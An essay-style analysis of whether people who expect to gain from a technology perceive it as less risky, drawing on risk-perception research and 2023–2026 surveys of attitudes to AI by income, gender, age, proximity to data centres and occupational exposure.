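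It is harder to tell how much of this has to do with benefits, because only one of the six vulnerability questions is about them. White men were the least likely to say that people like them were missing out on economic growth (29%), and nonwhite women were the most likely (55%). People who felt left out of the economy probably also gave higher risk ratings, since Satterfield and colleagues describe the answers about discrimination as typical of the whole set, but they report no separate figure for the economic question. Some of the other questions are close to being questions about risk itself. Someone who feels that she has little control over risks to her health is likely to rate health risks highly, whatever she gains from industry. Someone who thinks her whole world is falling apart may be pessimistic about everything, including risk.

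Actual income predicted little about perceived risk, with a coefficient of −0.01 when the analysis included education, vulnerability and several other traits. Income could still affect perceived risk indirectly, since poorer people have more reason to feel vulnerable. But on these figures, feeling that one is doing badly predicts perceived risk much better than income does.

### Defending a way of life

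Kahan, Braman and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, first in a draft, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), and then in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). They accepted that vulnerability plays a part but pointed out that race and gender still predicted perceived risk after Satterfield and colleagues had accounted for it. In their view, people believe or dismiss claims of danger in whatever way protects the values and standing of their group. They call this form of motivated reasoning identity-protective cognition. For example, a man who admires industry and the people who run it will resist the claim that industry is poisoning the country, even if he owns no shares, because accepting it would lower the standing of a way of life he values.

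To test this, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,844 Americans in 2004 and placed each on two scales. One ran from egalitarian to hierarchical. Hierarchical people were more likely to agree, for example, that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country". The other ran from solidaristic to individualistic, and measured how strongly people believed that everyone should look after themselves. The survey measured perceived risk by asking people how serious they thought the risks from nuclear power, global warming and pollution were.

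White men who were hierarchical and individualistic had the lowest average concern of any group, at 2.61. White men who were egalitarian and solidaristic averaged 3.23, which was not significantly different from the average for women or Black men with the same outlook. Almost half of white men were hierarchical individualists, compared with 8% of Black men. Once the analysis included the two outlook scales, race no longer predicted concern about the environment. The remaining gap between men and women came from hierarchical white men, and it disappeared when the analysis treated them as a separate group.

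A general sense of security might explain the same figures, so Kahan and colleagues also asked about the danger of an abortion to a woman's health, which they expected to worry hierarchical people more than egalitarian ones. They reasoned that easy access to abortion seems to devalue motherhood, which gives women in traditional communities much of their standing. Hierarchical people were indeed more worried, and among white hierarchical people, women were more worried than men. The people least concerned about pollution were therefore not fearless in general.

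That is good evidence that values matter, but it doesn't rule out vulnerability as an explanation. Black respondents saw more danger in abortion than white respondents did, and the two scales explained none of that difference. The coefficient for being Black was 0.16 without the scales and 0.17 with them. White men also had the lowest average concern about abortion, as they did about the environment. Vulnerability explains both results more easily than identity does. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan says there is no white male effect, only a "white male hierarch individualist effect". His data support that for environmental risks but not for abortion.

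Both explanations could easily be right. Satterfield and colleagues left worldviews out of their regressions, and Kahan and colleagues left out vulnerability, so neither team can tell how much its own result would shrink if it added the other's measure.

They also overlap more than the dispute suggests. The 2005 draft calls its explanation "cultural status anxiety" and describes people protecting the status they stand to lose if society comes to regard their activities as harmful. Status is part of a personal stake, as income and work are. Kahan and colleagues' work is therefore consistent with stakes affecting perceived risk, and it suggests that the important stake is often a group's standing rather than an individual's money. In their analysis of environmental risks, as in the one by Satterfield and colleagues, income had a coefficient of −0.01.

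Sharing gains more widely might reduce worry among people who see a technology as dangerous because they feel insecure and left out, but it will not do much for those who see danger because the technology stands for people and values they dislike.

### Turbines and gas wells

Income is a rough measure of what someone gains from a technology, because a rich person may get nothing from a particular factory. Some local projects allow a more direct comparison, since some residents receive money from them and others don't.

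In the best-known case, *Project WINDFARMperception*, van den Berg, Pedersen and colleagues (2008) studied how Dutch residents perceived the sound and sight of nearby wind farms, partly through a postal survey that 725 people answered. Pedersen and colleagues reported in a 2009 journal article that residents who earned money from the turbines were much less likely to find the noise annoying, even though the turbines were no quieter at their homes than at their neighbours'.

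This striking result concerns annoyance rather than perceived risk. A neighbour can hate the sound of a turbine without thinking it will hurt him. The result also has several possible explanations. The money may make the noise easier to bear, perhaps because the turning blades remind owners of their income. People who dislike turbines may have refused to have one, so those earning money were more tolerant from the start. Or the neighbours may be more annoyed because they resent putting up with noise for someone else's profit, in which case the gap between the two groups would come from this unfairness as much as from the owners' contentment.

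Resentment over who gains and who loses may affect how people judge wind turbines. Van den Berg (2009), in *Why is wind turbine noise noisier than other noise?*, notes that people living near modern wind farms find turbine noise more annoying than other important kinds of noise at the same sound level. His possible explanations include the rapid rise and fall of the noise, the look of the turbines, and how people think the benefits and harms are distributed. In the United States, *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (2019) reports that neighbours who thought the planning process was fair had more positive attitudes to their local turbines. The causation could run in either direction, because people who are happy with an outcome tend to find the process that led to it fair.

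A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need to follow the same households from before anyone signed a contract, or study a place where chance decided who got paid. The money would explain a fall in annoyance among residents who began to receive it, while resentment would better explain a rise among neighbours who received nothing.

A survey about natural gas found similar results with a different measure. In the shale gas boom, companies paid landowners in Pennsylvania for the right to drill. For *Landowner attitudes toward natural gas and wind farm development in northern Pennsylvania*, Jacquet (2012) surveyed 1,028 landowners in an area where gas and wind companies were building at the same time. Attitudes to gas depended heavily on people's views about the environment and on whether they had experience of leasing, development or work in the industry.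 So personal stakes and general values both mattered, as the dispute over the white male effect would suggest. Landowners were more negative about gas than about wind, and more divided over it. Jacquet measured overall attitudes, so a landowner with a lease could approve of drilling while believing that it might pollute his water.

Some of that approval may rest on experience. *Rural Landowners, Energy Leasing, and Patterns of Risk and Inequality in the Shale Gas Industry* combined surveys and interviews of landowners in northeastern Pennsylvania with a reading of their leases. Landowners tended to see themselves as beneficiaries of the industry rather than victims. They received substantial sums, they used their property rights to negotiate better terms, and environmental harm was fairly infrequent. A landowner who has had a gas well for years without trouble may therefore rate the danger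 as low. But his experience is a poor guide to that of neighbours without leases, who can live near the same wells and have no contract to negotiate.

Comparing whole areas hides these differences. Kriesky, Goldstein and colleagues (2013), in *Differing opinions about natural gas drilling in two adjacent counties*, polled 502 people in a heavily drilled Pennsylvania county and 799 in a neighbouring county with little drilling. Support was only slightly higher in the drilled county, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Heavy drilling brings payments to some residents and lorries, noise and worry to many more. A county average combines these groups, so it can't show how much gas money affects the views of the people who receive it.

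### Offering money to a Swiss village

Offering money to everyone who lives near an unwelcome project can reduce support for it, even if people who earn money from a turbine or a gas well are happier to live with it. *The Cost of Price Incentives*, a 1997 paper by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, describes the most famous test of such payments. In 1993 they asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store, whether they would accept it. About half said yes. When asked again and told that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate residents with thousands of dollars per person each year, only about a quarter said yes. Raising the offer persuaded almost none of the people who had refused.

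This measured stated acceptance. Ordinary economics predicts the opposite result, because offering money should persuade some people who had refused and put off no one who had agreed.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee themselves argue that the payment crowded out a sense of civic duty. Switzerland had to put its nuclear waste somewhere, and many villagers were willing to do their part. The offer of money changed the question from what they owed the country to what price they would accept. Some would have felt bribed. Others may have stopped thinking about duty and decided that the offer was a bad deal. On this explanation, the villagers think a leak is just as likely as before, but they have lost their reason for accepting that risk.

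The offer could also have signaled danger. People rarely pay strangers thousands of dollars a year to live next to something harmless, so a villager could reasonably conclude from the size of the payment that the government knew about a risk he did not. A larger benefit would then raise perceived risk, whereas the inverse relationship predicts that it would lower it. This would mean that good feelings about money don't make a hazard seem safer when the payment itself is suspicious.

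A researcher could tell these explanations apart by asking people to estimate the chance of a specific accident before and after the offer. The two problems have different solutions. If the villagers feel bribed, the government could recognise their contribution with a new school or clinic instead of cash, or let the village decide what it wants before anyone names a sum. If they take the money as a warning, a school would be just as alarming as cash. The government would do better to ask independent experts whom the villagers trust to assess the site first, and to promise compensation for any actual harm, so that the offer looks like insurance. A government that expected the site to be safe would expect this promise to cost little.

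Two differences may explain why the villagers of Wolfenschiessen reacted so badly to an offer of money when payment appears to work for turbines and gas wells. First, a Pennsylvania landowner is renting out his own land, which is an ordinary thing to do for money, and he can refuse. The Swiss villagers were considering a public duty, and each would have to live with whatever the village decided. Second, the landowners and turbine owners in the surveys had already made their deals, and anyone who found the idea offensive had presumably turned it down. The Swiss study included such people, as would any attempt to pay a whole community to accept a technology.

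## Who expects to gain from AI, and do they worry less?

Many people think AI will make money for somebody else. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a survey of 1,533 US workers that the polling company Ipsos carried out in June. In it, 51% said that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, 6% thought that workers would get most or all of the benefits, and one in seven thought that nobody would benefit. Groundwork is a left-leaning advocacy group, so it has a motive to publicise such figures, but a British university got a similar result with different wording.

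King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked 2,000 people in the UK in April where they thought AI's economic benefits would go. Sixty-five percent said to wealthy investors and large companies, 7% said society would share them fairly, and 6% said to workers whose productivity improves.

King's College London put the same question to 506 senior decision-makers in British businesses, who have more reason than most to expect a share of the gains, and 58% of them also chose investors and large companies. Excluding the 22% of the public and 7% of employers who answered "don't know" widens the gap between the two groups, with 83% of the public and 62% of employers choosing investors and large companies. Of all the employers surveyed, 60% also expect AI to increase income inequality and polarise society. The belief that AI's gains will be lopsided is therefore also common among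 people who are well placed to share in them.

### Who already benefits?

So far, AI users are mostly people who were already doing fairly well. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), run with the nonprofit Jobs for the Future and others, surveyed more than 17,000 US workers. It defines a "quality job" by pay and benefits, safety and respect, chances to advance, a voice in decisions and a workable schedule. Of the employees who use AI at least weekly, 52% have a quality job, compared with 32% of those who never use it. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) reports that, in the same study, only 28% of employees use AI at least weekly and 54% have never used it at work.

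The link between AI use and job quality doesn't show that AI improves jobs. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, describes AI users as more likely to "already hold quality jobs", which suggests that the good job usually came first. Some of the link also comes from how job quality is defined. The definition counts having a voice in decisions, including how an employer introduces new technology, so people who can choose their own AI tools will tend to score higher for that reason alone. Gallup interviewed more than 11,000 of the same people a year earlier, so it could check whether jobs get better after people start using AI.

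In the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, which covers 2025, 81% of people who had used generative AI agreed that it saves them time, and 52% agreed that it improves quality. These users could still think that the owners will collect most of the gains. A clerk who processes each invoice in half the time gains nothing if his employer gives him twice as many to process.

### Income and education

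Better-off workers are more likely to expect AI to benefit them. In Groundwork's survey, 46% of workers with a college degree and about 40% of those earning over $100,000 thought AI would help them with their work and improve their job. Only 19% of workers with a high school education did. Among workers earning less than $50,000, more than one in five thought AI would make their job harder or less fulfilling. Ten percent of them thought it would replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners.

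However, the better-off workers were no more optimistic about AI's effect on work in general. Two-thirds of all workers expected it to make work worse, by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people. Groundwork Collaborative reports that this share was consistent across income, education, race and gender. If high earners' good feelings about AI shaped all their views of it, as the affect heuristic predicts, fewer of them should have given this answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people had to choose between two descriptions of the future and could not say how bad they thought it would be. High and low earners who chose the same gloomy description could have differed a lot in how much it worried them.

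British graduates fit the inverse risk-benefit relationship even less well. King's College London compared workers who had a higher education qualification with those who did not:

| UK workers, April 2026 | Graduates | Non-graduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excited about AI making their own job easier or more interesting | 41% | 28% |
| Worried about AI replacing their own job | 45% | 34% |
| Think they are likely to need to retrain because of AI | 36% | 24% |
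| Expect no benefit if AI took over the routine parts of their job | 17% | 35% |

Graduates expect more good from AI than non-graduates do, but they also worry more, probably because AI can do more of their work and so is more able both to help and to replace them. Within each group, the people who are excited about AI may still be the ones who aren't worried, but a government can't assume that a group that expects to gain more will worry less.

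Employers come closer to the pattern expected from personal stakes, since they saw less risk to jobs than the public did. Among employers, 37% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, compared with 57% of the public. Another 49% of employers thought it would create at least as many as it eliminates, compared with 17% of the public. Excluding the "don't knows", 43% of employers and 77% of the public expected heavy net job losses. Half of the employers said that if AI meant they needed fewer staff, they would see redundancies as a straightforward business decision or even a positive step.

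Employers may also expect fewer job losses because they know their own hiring plans. Only 26% of them expected AI to replace more than a quarter of their entry-level roles within three years. The public had to guess about entry-level roles everywhere, and 44% expected losses on that scale. Employers could be right about their own firms but wrong about the country, or their views on both could be wishful thinking. They were nearly as worried as the public about the economic impact of job losses (63% against 69%), so they seem to differ from the public more over how likely the losses are than over how bad they would be.

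Income and education usually go together, but they had opposite links with attitudes to AI in the most careful British survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute. In late 2024, 3,513 UK residents gave separate ratings of benefit and concern for eight uses of AI, including driverless cars, chatbots and software that assesses cancer risk from a scan. The researchers combined the two ratings into a "net benefit" score, which is higher the more a person's sense of benefit outweighs their concern. They recruited extra people on low incomes, whom surveys often miss.

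People with a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size, had lower net benefit scores for most of the eight uses. This held when the analysis controlled for age, sex, education, ethnicity, digital skills and several other traits. It is consistent with the idea that people who gain less from AI think worse of it. But graduates also had lower scores than non-graduates for most uses, even though they use AI most at work and expect the most help from it. The exceptions were driverless cars and robotic care assistants.

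The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that graduates may be more critical because they have had more exposure to AI's risks, and that people on low incomes may fear unfair decisions about welfare benefits and loans. The second suggestion describes a real difference in danger, since a faulty program for assessing welfare claims can only hurt people who make them. Similarly, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public, and they were more likely to worry that it would lead to false accusations. Such dangers can't fully explain the income gap, though, because the gap appeared for most of the uses and only two of them involve decisions about loans or benefits.

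Two features of the analysis make the income result hard to interpret. A low net benefit score can come from seeing more to fear or less to gain, so the result doesn't show that poorer people see more danger. The researchers also controlled for whether people think technology makes society better or worse, which is close to the attitude they were trying to explain. If having little money makes people more pessimistic about technology in general, this control hides part of the effect of income, and the true link could be stronger than the one they report.

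The survey also gives only limited support to the idea that minorities see more risk in AI because they are disadvantaged. Asian respondents were more likely than others to think the benefits outweighed the concerns for most uses, even with income and education held constant. Black respondents were less likely to think so for most uses, but that difference was not statistically significant after the controls. In the United States, by contrast, Groundwork found that 12% of Black workers expected AI to replace their job outright, compared with 4% of white workers.

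### Women and men

American women now use chatbots about as much as men do, but they expect less good to come of AI. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 47% of women and 50% of men said in February that they ever used chatbots, up from 28% and 39% two years earlier. 17% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on them over the next 20 years and 33% expected a negative one, compared with 29% and 27% of men. Women were also more likely than men to expect a negative effect on society (43% to 36%).

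Men's greater enthusiasm for AI could partly reflect what men and women have each got out of it so far. Thirty-five percent of men and 25% of women say that chatbots help their productivity. Among chatbot users, the figures are about 70% of men and 53% of women. Men are also somewhat more likely to use chatbots every day, which could be either a cause or a result of their enthusiasm.

Beatrice Magistro, a political scientist at Northeastern University, and her colleagues tested whether women are more averse to risk in general, or have more to lose from AI in particular, as two other possible explanations in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. The researchers surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. People rated how far they agreed that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women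 think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men* gives average scores of 4.87 out of 10 for women and 4.38 for men. The gap is small, and neither average is above 5, so in 2023 neither sex leaned towards thinking the risks were greater.

The researchers measured risk aversion with questions about lotteries, and exposure by how much automation and AI could affect a person's work. Both helped to explain the gap between women and men. Northeastern University (2026) reports that women were more sceptical than men about AI at work only when its economic outcome was uncertain. This counts against the idea that women simply dislike AI, because people who dislike it should stay sceptical even when it is guaranteed to turn out well.

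Evidence from cases where a good outcome is certain is less useful for telling whether risk aversion or exposure explains women's greater worry. Certainty removes both reasons for worry, since a cautious person no longer has a gamble to refuse and an exposed person no longer has a loss to fear. Which explanation is right matters for policy. If women weigh the same risk more heavily, they accept less risk than men, and a better estimate of the risk won't resolve the disagreement. If they face a bigger risk, the sensible response is to reduce it.

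Women may be faring worse from AI than men. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, reports that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree. It is unclear whether AI caused this difference. If threatened jobs were the main reason women are more wary of AI, the gap should be widest when researchers ask about jobs. But in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of about 1,150 people, men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing jobs (2.95 against 2.83). Women were more afraid of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95), a risk that is presumably as bad for men as for women.

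A King's College London survey allows a cleaner comparison, though it wasn't designed for that purpose. It asked parents how they felt about AI's effect on their children's careers. Mothers and fathers have roughly the same stake in this, since on average they have the same children, but 56% of mothers were worried and 9% excited, compared with 43% and 22% of fathers. A difference in personal stakes can hardly explain that gap, but a difference in risk aversion or in general feelings about AI could. The survey also found a gap among university students, whose education and prospects are more alike than those of men and women at large. Among these students, 52% of men and 39% of women agreed that AI is positive for humanity.

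Differences in what men and women stand to gain probably explain some of the gender gap in worry about AI, but seem unlikely to explain most of it.

### Why do the young expect the most harm?

Young adults are the most likely to use AI chatbots, but they are not the least worried about AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots in February, more than in any other age group. It also reports that 48% of Americans under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The table also includes a question from a different Pew survey, conducted in June, about whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States.

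| US adults, 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use chatbots daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| The same, leaving out people who were not sure | 52% | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Expect a positive effect on themselves | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
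| Expect fewer jobs (June) | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |

Uncertainty explains some of the age gap, since 21% of people over 65 were not sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those under 30. Excluding those who were unsure, the three older groups worry at nearly the same rate and the under-30s are about eight points higher, so worry doesn't decline steadily with age. Heavy use doesn't explain why the youngest adults differ, because people aged 30 to 49 are just as likely to use chatbots daily.

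Expected job loss doesn't explain in any simple way why adults under 30 are gloomier about AI than older adults. In June, the younger group was no more likely than people aged 30 to 64 to think that AI would lead to fewer jobs.

It better explains why young people's views have changed. In 2024, they were the least concerned of the four age groups. The next table uses two Pew Research Center series to show how many percentage points each answer rose or fell by 2026.

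| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65+ | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The more an age group came to expect job losses, the more its concern grew. With only four groups, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, and a more negative view of AI in general could have raised both numbers among the young. But fear for jobs is a plausible reason the youngest adults caught up with older ones. In June, 55% of the youngest adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 59% of people aged 65 and over. The young stand out on Pew's question about the next 20 years, but not on this one.

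Job loss could still explain the gap over the next 20 years if the same loss would hurt the young more. A 25-year-old who expects AI to take entry-level work has most of a career at stake, while a 60-year-old may expect to retire first. King's College London found that 44% of British workers aged 16 to 29 thought they were likely to need to retrain because of AI, compared with 36% of those aged 30 to 44 and 16% of those aged 45 to 64. Among the public, 38% named junior and entry-level professionals as some of the workers most at risk, while 12% named senior managers.

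British students complicate this explanation because they are more pessimistic than the public about jobs but more positive about AI. Among students, 62% expect AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level jobs within three years, compared with 44% of the public, and 34% expect job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22%. Yet 43% of students think AI is positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, and 56% are excited about the new job opportunities it may bring, compared with 28%. So fear for jobs doesn't have to turn young people against AI, at least while they expect to get some of the new jobs. Students are only part of their generation, though, and may be unusually hopeful.

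Young Americans may also have noticed harms from their own use of AI. Twenty percent of adults under 30 told Pew that chatbots hurt their creativity, while 25% said chatbots help it. Among chatbot users, about 30% of those under 30 report harm to their creativity, compared with 23% of people aged 30 to 49 and 9% of those over 65. In Britain, 46% of female students think AI tools are making their ability to think for themselves worse, and only 26% think the tools are improving it, yet nearly all of them use AI. A student may use it heavily because her classmates do and she doesn't want to fall behind, in which case her use doesn't show that she expects to gain from it overall.

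Young adults are therefore hard to explain mainly if we equate using AI with gaining from it. Adults under 30 are less likely than those aged 30 to 64 to expect AI to affect them positively, and more likely to expect it to affect them negatively. They also expect more harm to society. This is what we would expect if people who foresee personal gains worry less, although a generally pessimistic person would give the same answers to both questions even if neither belief influenced the other.

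People over 65 are the least likely to expect a personal gain from AI, at 17%, but they don't expect more harm to society than middle-aged people do. Many are retired, so they can miss out on AI's benefits without losing anything. This fits the replication by Efendić and colleagues, in which telling people that a benefit was low did not raise the risk they perceived. Expecting a loss seems to affect how risky people think AI is more than expecting no gain does.

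### Living next to a data centre

People who live near an AI data centre face the noise and the strain on local water and electricity supplies, while most of the gains go to customers and shareholders elsewhere. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their local area, 48% strongly, according to Gallup. A smaller share, 52%, feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

Many of the opponents must use chatbots themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use them, so unless the two surveys reached very different people, at least a fifth of adults both use chatbots and oppose a local data centre. These positions are consistent, because users get the same chatbot wherever the data centre stands and would rather it stood near someone else. Their opposition shows low risk acceptance, but it could come from fear of water shortages, resentment at bearing costs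 for other people's profit, or a dislike of AI unrelated to the building. Most Americans also don't live near a planned data centre, so many respondents were judging a hypothetical one.

Developers and local governments could offer residents near data centres a share of the gains, such as lower electricity bills or money for schools. That could backfire, as the offer of money did in Wolfenschiessen. Residents who turn down the discount will still live next to the data centre.

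## Do workers whose jobs are exposed to AI see it as more risky?

For most working-age people, the most direct personal stake in AI is their job. British graduates worry more than non-graduates about AI replacing them, probably because AI can do more of the work graduates do. Researchers can test this explanation with surveys that record people's jobs, by checking whether people in the jobs most exposed to AI feel the most threatened.

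### How to score a job

Occupational exposure starts from a list of tasks. The usual list is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, which matches 923 occupations with the tasks that people in them perform. For each task, a rater (often a language model) judges whether AI could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use four classes, which they take from the most widely used scores, by Eloundou and colleagues:

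- E0: AI cannot halve the time, as with most physical work.
- E1: a general-purpose AI system can do it alone.
- E2: AI can do it only with extra software or access to the company's own systems.
- E3: AI can do it only by interpreting images or video.

An E1 task scores 1, an E0 task scores 0, and the other two score ½. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes:

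Exposure = sum of (share of time × task score)

The accounting clerk's job might come out like this:

| Task | Share of time | Class | Share × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booking invoices | 50% | E1 | 0.50 |
| Checking the books against clients' bank records | 30% | E2 | 0.15 |
| Collecting papers from clients in person | 20% | E0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | 0.65 |

The ½ weight on E2 tasks is a convention. Counting only the work that AI can do alone lowers the clerk's exposure to 0.50, and counting E2 tasks in full raises it to 0.80. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the answer depends on how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet. In their own index, the choice of weight determines whether they count more or fewer exposed workers than Eloundou and colleagues.

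The scores also go out of date. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tasks in 2023, and economists still use those ratings in 2026, although AI systems can now carry out multi-step tasks in browsers and office software.

A high exposure score doesn't show whether a worker will gain or lose from AI. Suppose the accounting firm has four such clerks and AI halves the time they spend booking invoices. Each clerk saves a quarter of the week, so the owner could do the same work with three clerks, or keep all four and take on a third more clients. The exposure score is 0.65 either way. The fourth clerk's job depends on whether the firm can find those clients. Even general paediatricians have an exposure of 48% in the 2023 scores, but a doctor who writes up her notes in half the time has more time for patients.

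*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preprint on Western Europe, reports that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to improve their earnings and job prospects. If personal stakes shape perceived risk, exposure alone should be a rather poor predictor of whether workers see AI as risky.

### One chance in five

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 21% in the occupations that were more exposed by the 2023 scores and 16% in the less exposed ones.

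Workers in exposed jobs see more risk to themselves, but the five-point gap is small compared with the differences between individuals. Among workers who don't use AI in their job, 53% put their risk below 5%, but the group's average was 18%, so the other 47% must have averaged about 33% or more.

The averages are probably too high. In 2024, US workers told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they had a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason in the next 12 months, which comes to about 24% over two years. Taken literally, the averages would mean that AI accounts for more than four-fifths of all the job losses workers expect. Expectations may have worsened since 2024, but naming one frightening cause in the question probably also raised the answers. The wording matters less for comparing groups, as long as it raised everyone's answers similarly.

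A bigger problem for those comparisons is that Hartley and colleagues didn't ask everyone the question until March 2026. They left it out of the first wave, and in the next four waves they asked only people who use AI at work. The non-users' average therefore comes from a single wave, while the users' average can draw on a year of answers. If the figures for more and less exposed occupations pool all the waves, they mostly describe people who use AI at work.

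Other surveys only partly confirm that exposed workers are more afraid. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) analysed a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, conducted with support from the AI developer Google DeepMind. Forty percent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This is consistent with exposed workers being more afraid, since white-collar work tends to score higher for exposure. But the figures combine all four countries, and some of the gap may be due to the Indian respondents, who were unusually worried about automation and unusually likely to be white-collar (84%).

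The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests otherwise. In December 2025, workers in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%) were the most worried about losing their jobs to AI, compared with 15% in services to firms. Yet Pew Research Center's *Workers’ views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (2023) listed hotels, restaurants and personal services among the industries least exposed to AI. The Boston Fed surveyed only about 1,300 household heads, so each industry's figure is based on few people. But if workers in less exposed industries are more worried, exposure is unlikely to be the main source of fear.

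Exposed workers were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI in Pew's survey. In information and technology, 32% expected AI to help them more than it hurt them over the next 20 years, and 11% expected the reverse. Among all workers, the figures were 19% and 17%. Those answers date from the first months of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how the same workers feel in 2026.

*Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative survey that asked British workers whether they expected to win or lose from AI at work, rather than guessing from their occupation. Twenty-four percent expected to lose and 10% expected to win, so about two-thirds expected neither. Exposure scores correlated with these expectations but could not explain them. Education, gender, age and sector also mattered. A researcher who used exposure scores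 in place of workers' own expectations would therefore misjudge many people's stakes, and might also misread their politics. The expected winners and losers supported redistribution to a similar degree but disagreed about immigration and about investment in education and training.

### Does using AI make workers more afraid?

In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers' estimates of their chance of losing their job to AI depended slightly more on whether they used AI at work than on whether their occupation was exposed to it. Users put the chance at 25%, compared with 18% for non-users. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher. This held within broad occupational groups and after controlling for gender, race, age and education. But the typical user spends only five hours a week with AI, so hours of use explain only a small part of the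 differences in workers' estimates.

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by using it. On this account, a worker who uses AI to polish her emails finds it helpful, but one who sees it do the central part of her job realises that it could do that work without her. To test this, they split users into those with above-median and below-median fear and compared what each group used AI for.

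| Use AI at work for | High-fear users | Low-fear users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

The gap for writing is large and the others are modest. But the table may not separate core tasks from drafting, because nobody asked workers which tasks were central to their jobs. Writing is surely central for lawyers, who were among the most likely to use AI for it, but lawyers who use AI put their risk at only 11%. Software developers see AI do the central part of their job more than almost anyone, and those who use it put their risk at 26%, about the same as the average user. These groups are small, with 69 lawyers and 228 developers,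 but both should have been more afraid if workers learn their risk by seeing AI do their core tasks.

The link between hours of AI use and fear also has other possible explanations. The occupational groups are broad enough that "Legal" covers both barristers and the assistants who search their documents, and the assistants may use AI more and have more reason to worry. Firms that are already short of money may also push their staff to use AI, in which case jobs would be at risk because of the firm's finances rather than the software. Or workers who already fear for their jobs may use AI more to avoid falling behind.

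An early experiment found that using AI didn't cause fear. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. Half, chosen at random, were told to use ChatGPT, and the rest were told not to.

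Those who used the model were no more likely to expect a machine, or a person with better technical skills, to take their job within five years. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Brief use therefore improved people's view of AI in general, consistent with the inverse risk-benefit relationship, but did not change their fear for their own jobs. The session lasted about half an hour and the model was far weaker than today's, so months of work with a current system could easily have a different effect.

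### Non-users who see a bigger threat

The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found that workers who don't use AI are more likely than those who do to call it a threat to jobs. The gap was 31 percentage points in a survey of over 1,500 US workers, described in the group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*.

The two surveys might be compatible, because Hartley and colleagues asked about people's own jobs and this question was about jobs in general. Workers often answer the two questions very differently. In the Boston Fed's survey, 10% worried about losing their own job to AI, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. A non-user might have read about mass unemployment and still feel that his own job was safe.

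EIG also asked workers about their own careers, so it is possible to check. Non-users were 18 points more likely to see a threat there too. Since a third of the sample didn't use AI, the two gaps imply roughly these shares:

| See AI as a threat to | Non-users | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs in general | 63% | 32% |
| Their own career | 36% | 18% |

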